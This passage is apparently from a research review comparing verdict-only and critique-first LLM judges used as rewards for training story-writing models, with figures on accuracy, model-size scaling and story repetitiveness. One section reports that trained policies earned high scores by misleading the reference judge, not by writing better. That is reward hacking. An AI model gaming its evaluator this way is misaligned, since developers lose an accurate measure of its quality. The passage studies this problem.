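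Whitehouse and colleagues had used the idea in a form that does affect training. J1's consistency reward is 1 if the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise, so a correct verdict in one order can receive no reward. This changes the pattern of rewards, not just their scale. On PPE Correctness, the share of pairs that the 8-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, and the share on which its choice depended on the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. Its accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%.

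J1 also has a pointwise version, trained on the same pairs, which scores each answer alone, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores. It judged 53.8% of the pairs correctly and gave tied scores on 9.4%. On human preferences, however, the pairwise judge scored 60.3% and the pointwise judge 54.9%. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the pointwise judge to the pairwise judge's level. Whitehouse and colleagues measured only static accuracy and trained no policies on J1's verdicts.

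### Larger judges and larger writers

Using a judge larger than the writer it trains can help. The table lists some of the best combinations of judge and writer, with the average rating of each writer's five best snapshots.

| Writer | Judge | Format | Average of five best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B | Verdict-only | 1645 |
| 4B | 14B | Verdict-only | 1630 |
| 4B | 8B | Verdict-only | 1513 |
| 4B | 8B | Critique-first | 1488 |
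| 4B | 4B | Verdict-only | 1467 |
| 4B | 14B | Critique-first | 1437 |

With a 4-billion-parameter writer, replacing the 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with the 14-billion-parameter one raised the writer's rating by 163 points, more than the average advantage of verdict-only over critique-first judges. Larger critique-first judges also trained better writers overall, but the 14-billion-parameter judge trained a slightly worse writer than the 8-billion-parameter one.

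Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula relating rating to model size. On average, doubling the size of a verdict-only judge goes with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the size of the writer it trains goes with a gain of 176. For critique-first judges, the gains are 116 and 119. The formula has six adjustable numbers fitted to only 16 results, so these figures describe this experiment and may not hold for larger models.

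A larger writer didn't always help. Under a 4-billion-parameter critique-first judge, the two smallest writers were still near their best at the end, while the 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter writer at about step 130. A more capable writer may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. With 12 billion parameters split between writer and judge, a larger writer and smaller judge scored higher when the judge gave only a verdict (1645 against 1513), but a smaller writer and larger judge scored higher when the judge critiqued first (1488 against 1402).

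None of these comparisons adjusts for computing time. A verdict takes a few tokens, while J1's critiques settled at around 500. With the computing time a critique-first judge needs, a developer could probably run a considerably larger verdict-only judge. If the results hold, this would widen the verdict-only format's practical advantage.

### When the reference judge also reasons

A similar experiment produced the opposite ranking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120B, which writes its reasoning before its verdict, as the reference judge. It scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. They trained the critique-first judges to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, then trained them further with GRPO.

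Policies trained on verdict-only judges eventually earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, while the reference judge's scores for them collapsed. The reference judge's scores kept rising for policies trained on critique-first judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agreement figures in the table measure how closely each judge's scores matched the reference judge's, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

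| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policy's score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, 14B | Fine-tuning on scores | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| Verdict-only, 14B, with the reference judge's criteria | Fine-tuning on scores | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Critique-first, 4B | GRPO alone | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| Critique-first, 8B | GRPO alone | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| Critique-first, 4B | Imitation, then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
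| Critique-first, 8B | Imitation, then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Static accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well a judge would work in training. The policy trained with the highest-agreement judge collapsed, while one trained with a judge almost 4 points lower kept improving. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point, but only the one that had imitated the reference judge's reasoning produced a highly rated policy.

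That detail may reconcile the two studies. All of Raychev and colleagues' critique-first judges in the main comparison were trained by GRPO alone, the method that also failed here. In both experiments, the judges that did best were also the most similar to the reference judge. Verdict-only judges did best when the reference gave only a verdict, and judges that had copied the reference's reasoning did best when it reasoned. A writer that scores well with one kind of judge may simply be more likely to score well with another of the same kind.

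Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the scores rose because the policies' outputs misled the reference judge, so the rise doesn't show that the policies wrote better. A smaller test with pairwise judges had the same result. It rewarded each answer by its win rate against the rest of its group, and training took about six times as long as with pointwise judges.

### How much the reference judge can settle

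The two kinds of judge in Raychev and colleagues' experiment differed in training method as well as format. The verdict-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning and the critique-first judges by GRPO, so either the written reasoning or the training method could explain the weaker writers. Training a verdict-only judge with GRPO would help separate the two explanations. The experiment can help a developer choose between the two complete recipes, but it doesn't show that written reasoning makes a judge worse at training writers.

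The reference judge is also the same kind of model as every verdict-only judge in the comparison, a Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning to give only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 models when stories no longer resemble the training data. The reference judge and the verdict-only judges might then agree because they share those preferences, regardless of the quality of the writing. To test this, one could compare the reference judge with the original 32-billion-parameter model on human stories and on stories from early and late in training.

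The researchers also used a second judge, a much larger Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared the best snapshots of the 4-billion-parameter writers, using 40 prompts for each of two judge sizes.

| Judge that trained the writers | Wins for the verdict-only writer | Wins expected from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| 14B | 25 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Both | 42 of 80 | 60 of 80 |

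The last column is calculated from the gaps in peak rating. A result of 42 out of 80 is compatible with a true win rate between about 42% and 63%, so the second judge's verdicts don't establish which kind of writer is better. But that range excludes the 75% that the ratings imply. Either the second judge's verdicts were too noisy to detect a real difference, or much of the difference appears only in the reference judge's verdicts. The second judge saw each pair in only one order, chosen at random. It was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it is hardly an independent check.

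No human read the stories for this comparison. The reference judge's 79% agreement with Reddit votes is for stories written by people, and LitBench's judge was barely better than guessing on writing from other sources. The firmest conclusion is therefore only that accuracy on fixed pairs did not predict which judge would train the writer that the reference judge preferred.

### The same opening line

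A highly rated writer can still be repetitive. When the 4-billion-parameter writer trained on a verdict-only judge of the same size reached its peak rating, 94% of its stories opened with the same line, even though they answered different prompts. It also repeated lines more often than its counterpart trained on a critique-first judge, though the stories converged in style under both kinds of judge.

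Pairwise judging gives a writer no reason to avoid reusing an opening, because the judge sees only the two stories being compared. An opening that wins a few early comparisons can spread until nearly every story has it. It then no longer affects the verdict, since both stories in a pair usually share it. A reader might like the opening in one story but would be tired of it after ten.

The problem extends beyond this experiment. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that most evaluations of generated fiction use overall ratings of quality, novelty or satisfaction, which can hide sameness across stories. It cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI help improved individual stories but made them more alike, and Xu and colleagues' finding that different models independently reused the same narrative moves.

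One remedy is to reward variety among stories as well as the quality of each one. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a model further on creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning with a reward for variety in genre, style, tone and names across a set of stories, while maintaining basic quality. That reward would discourage a writer from giving every hero the same name, but it might miss a shared first line unless the measure of style captured it.
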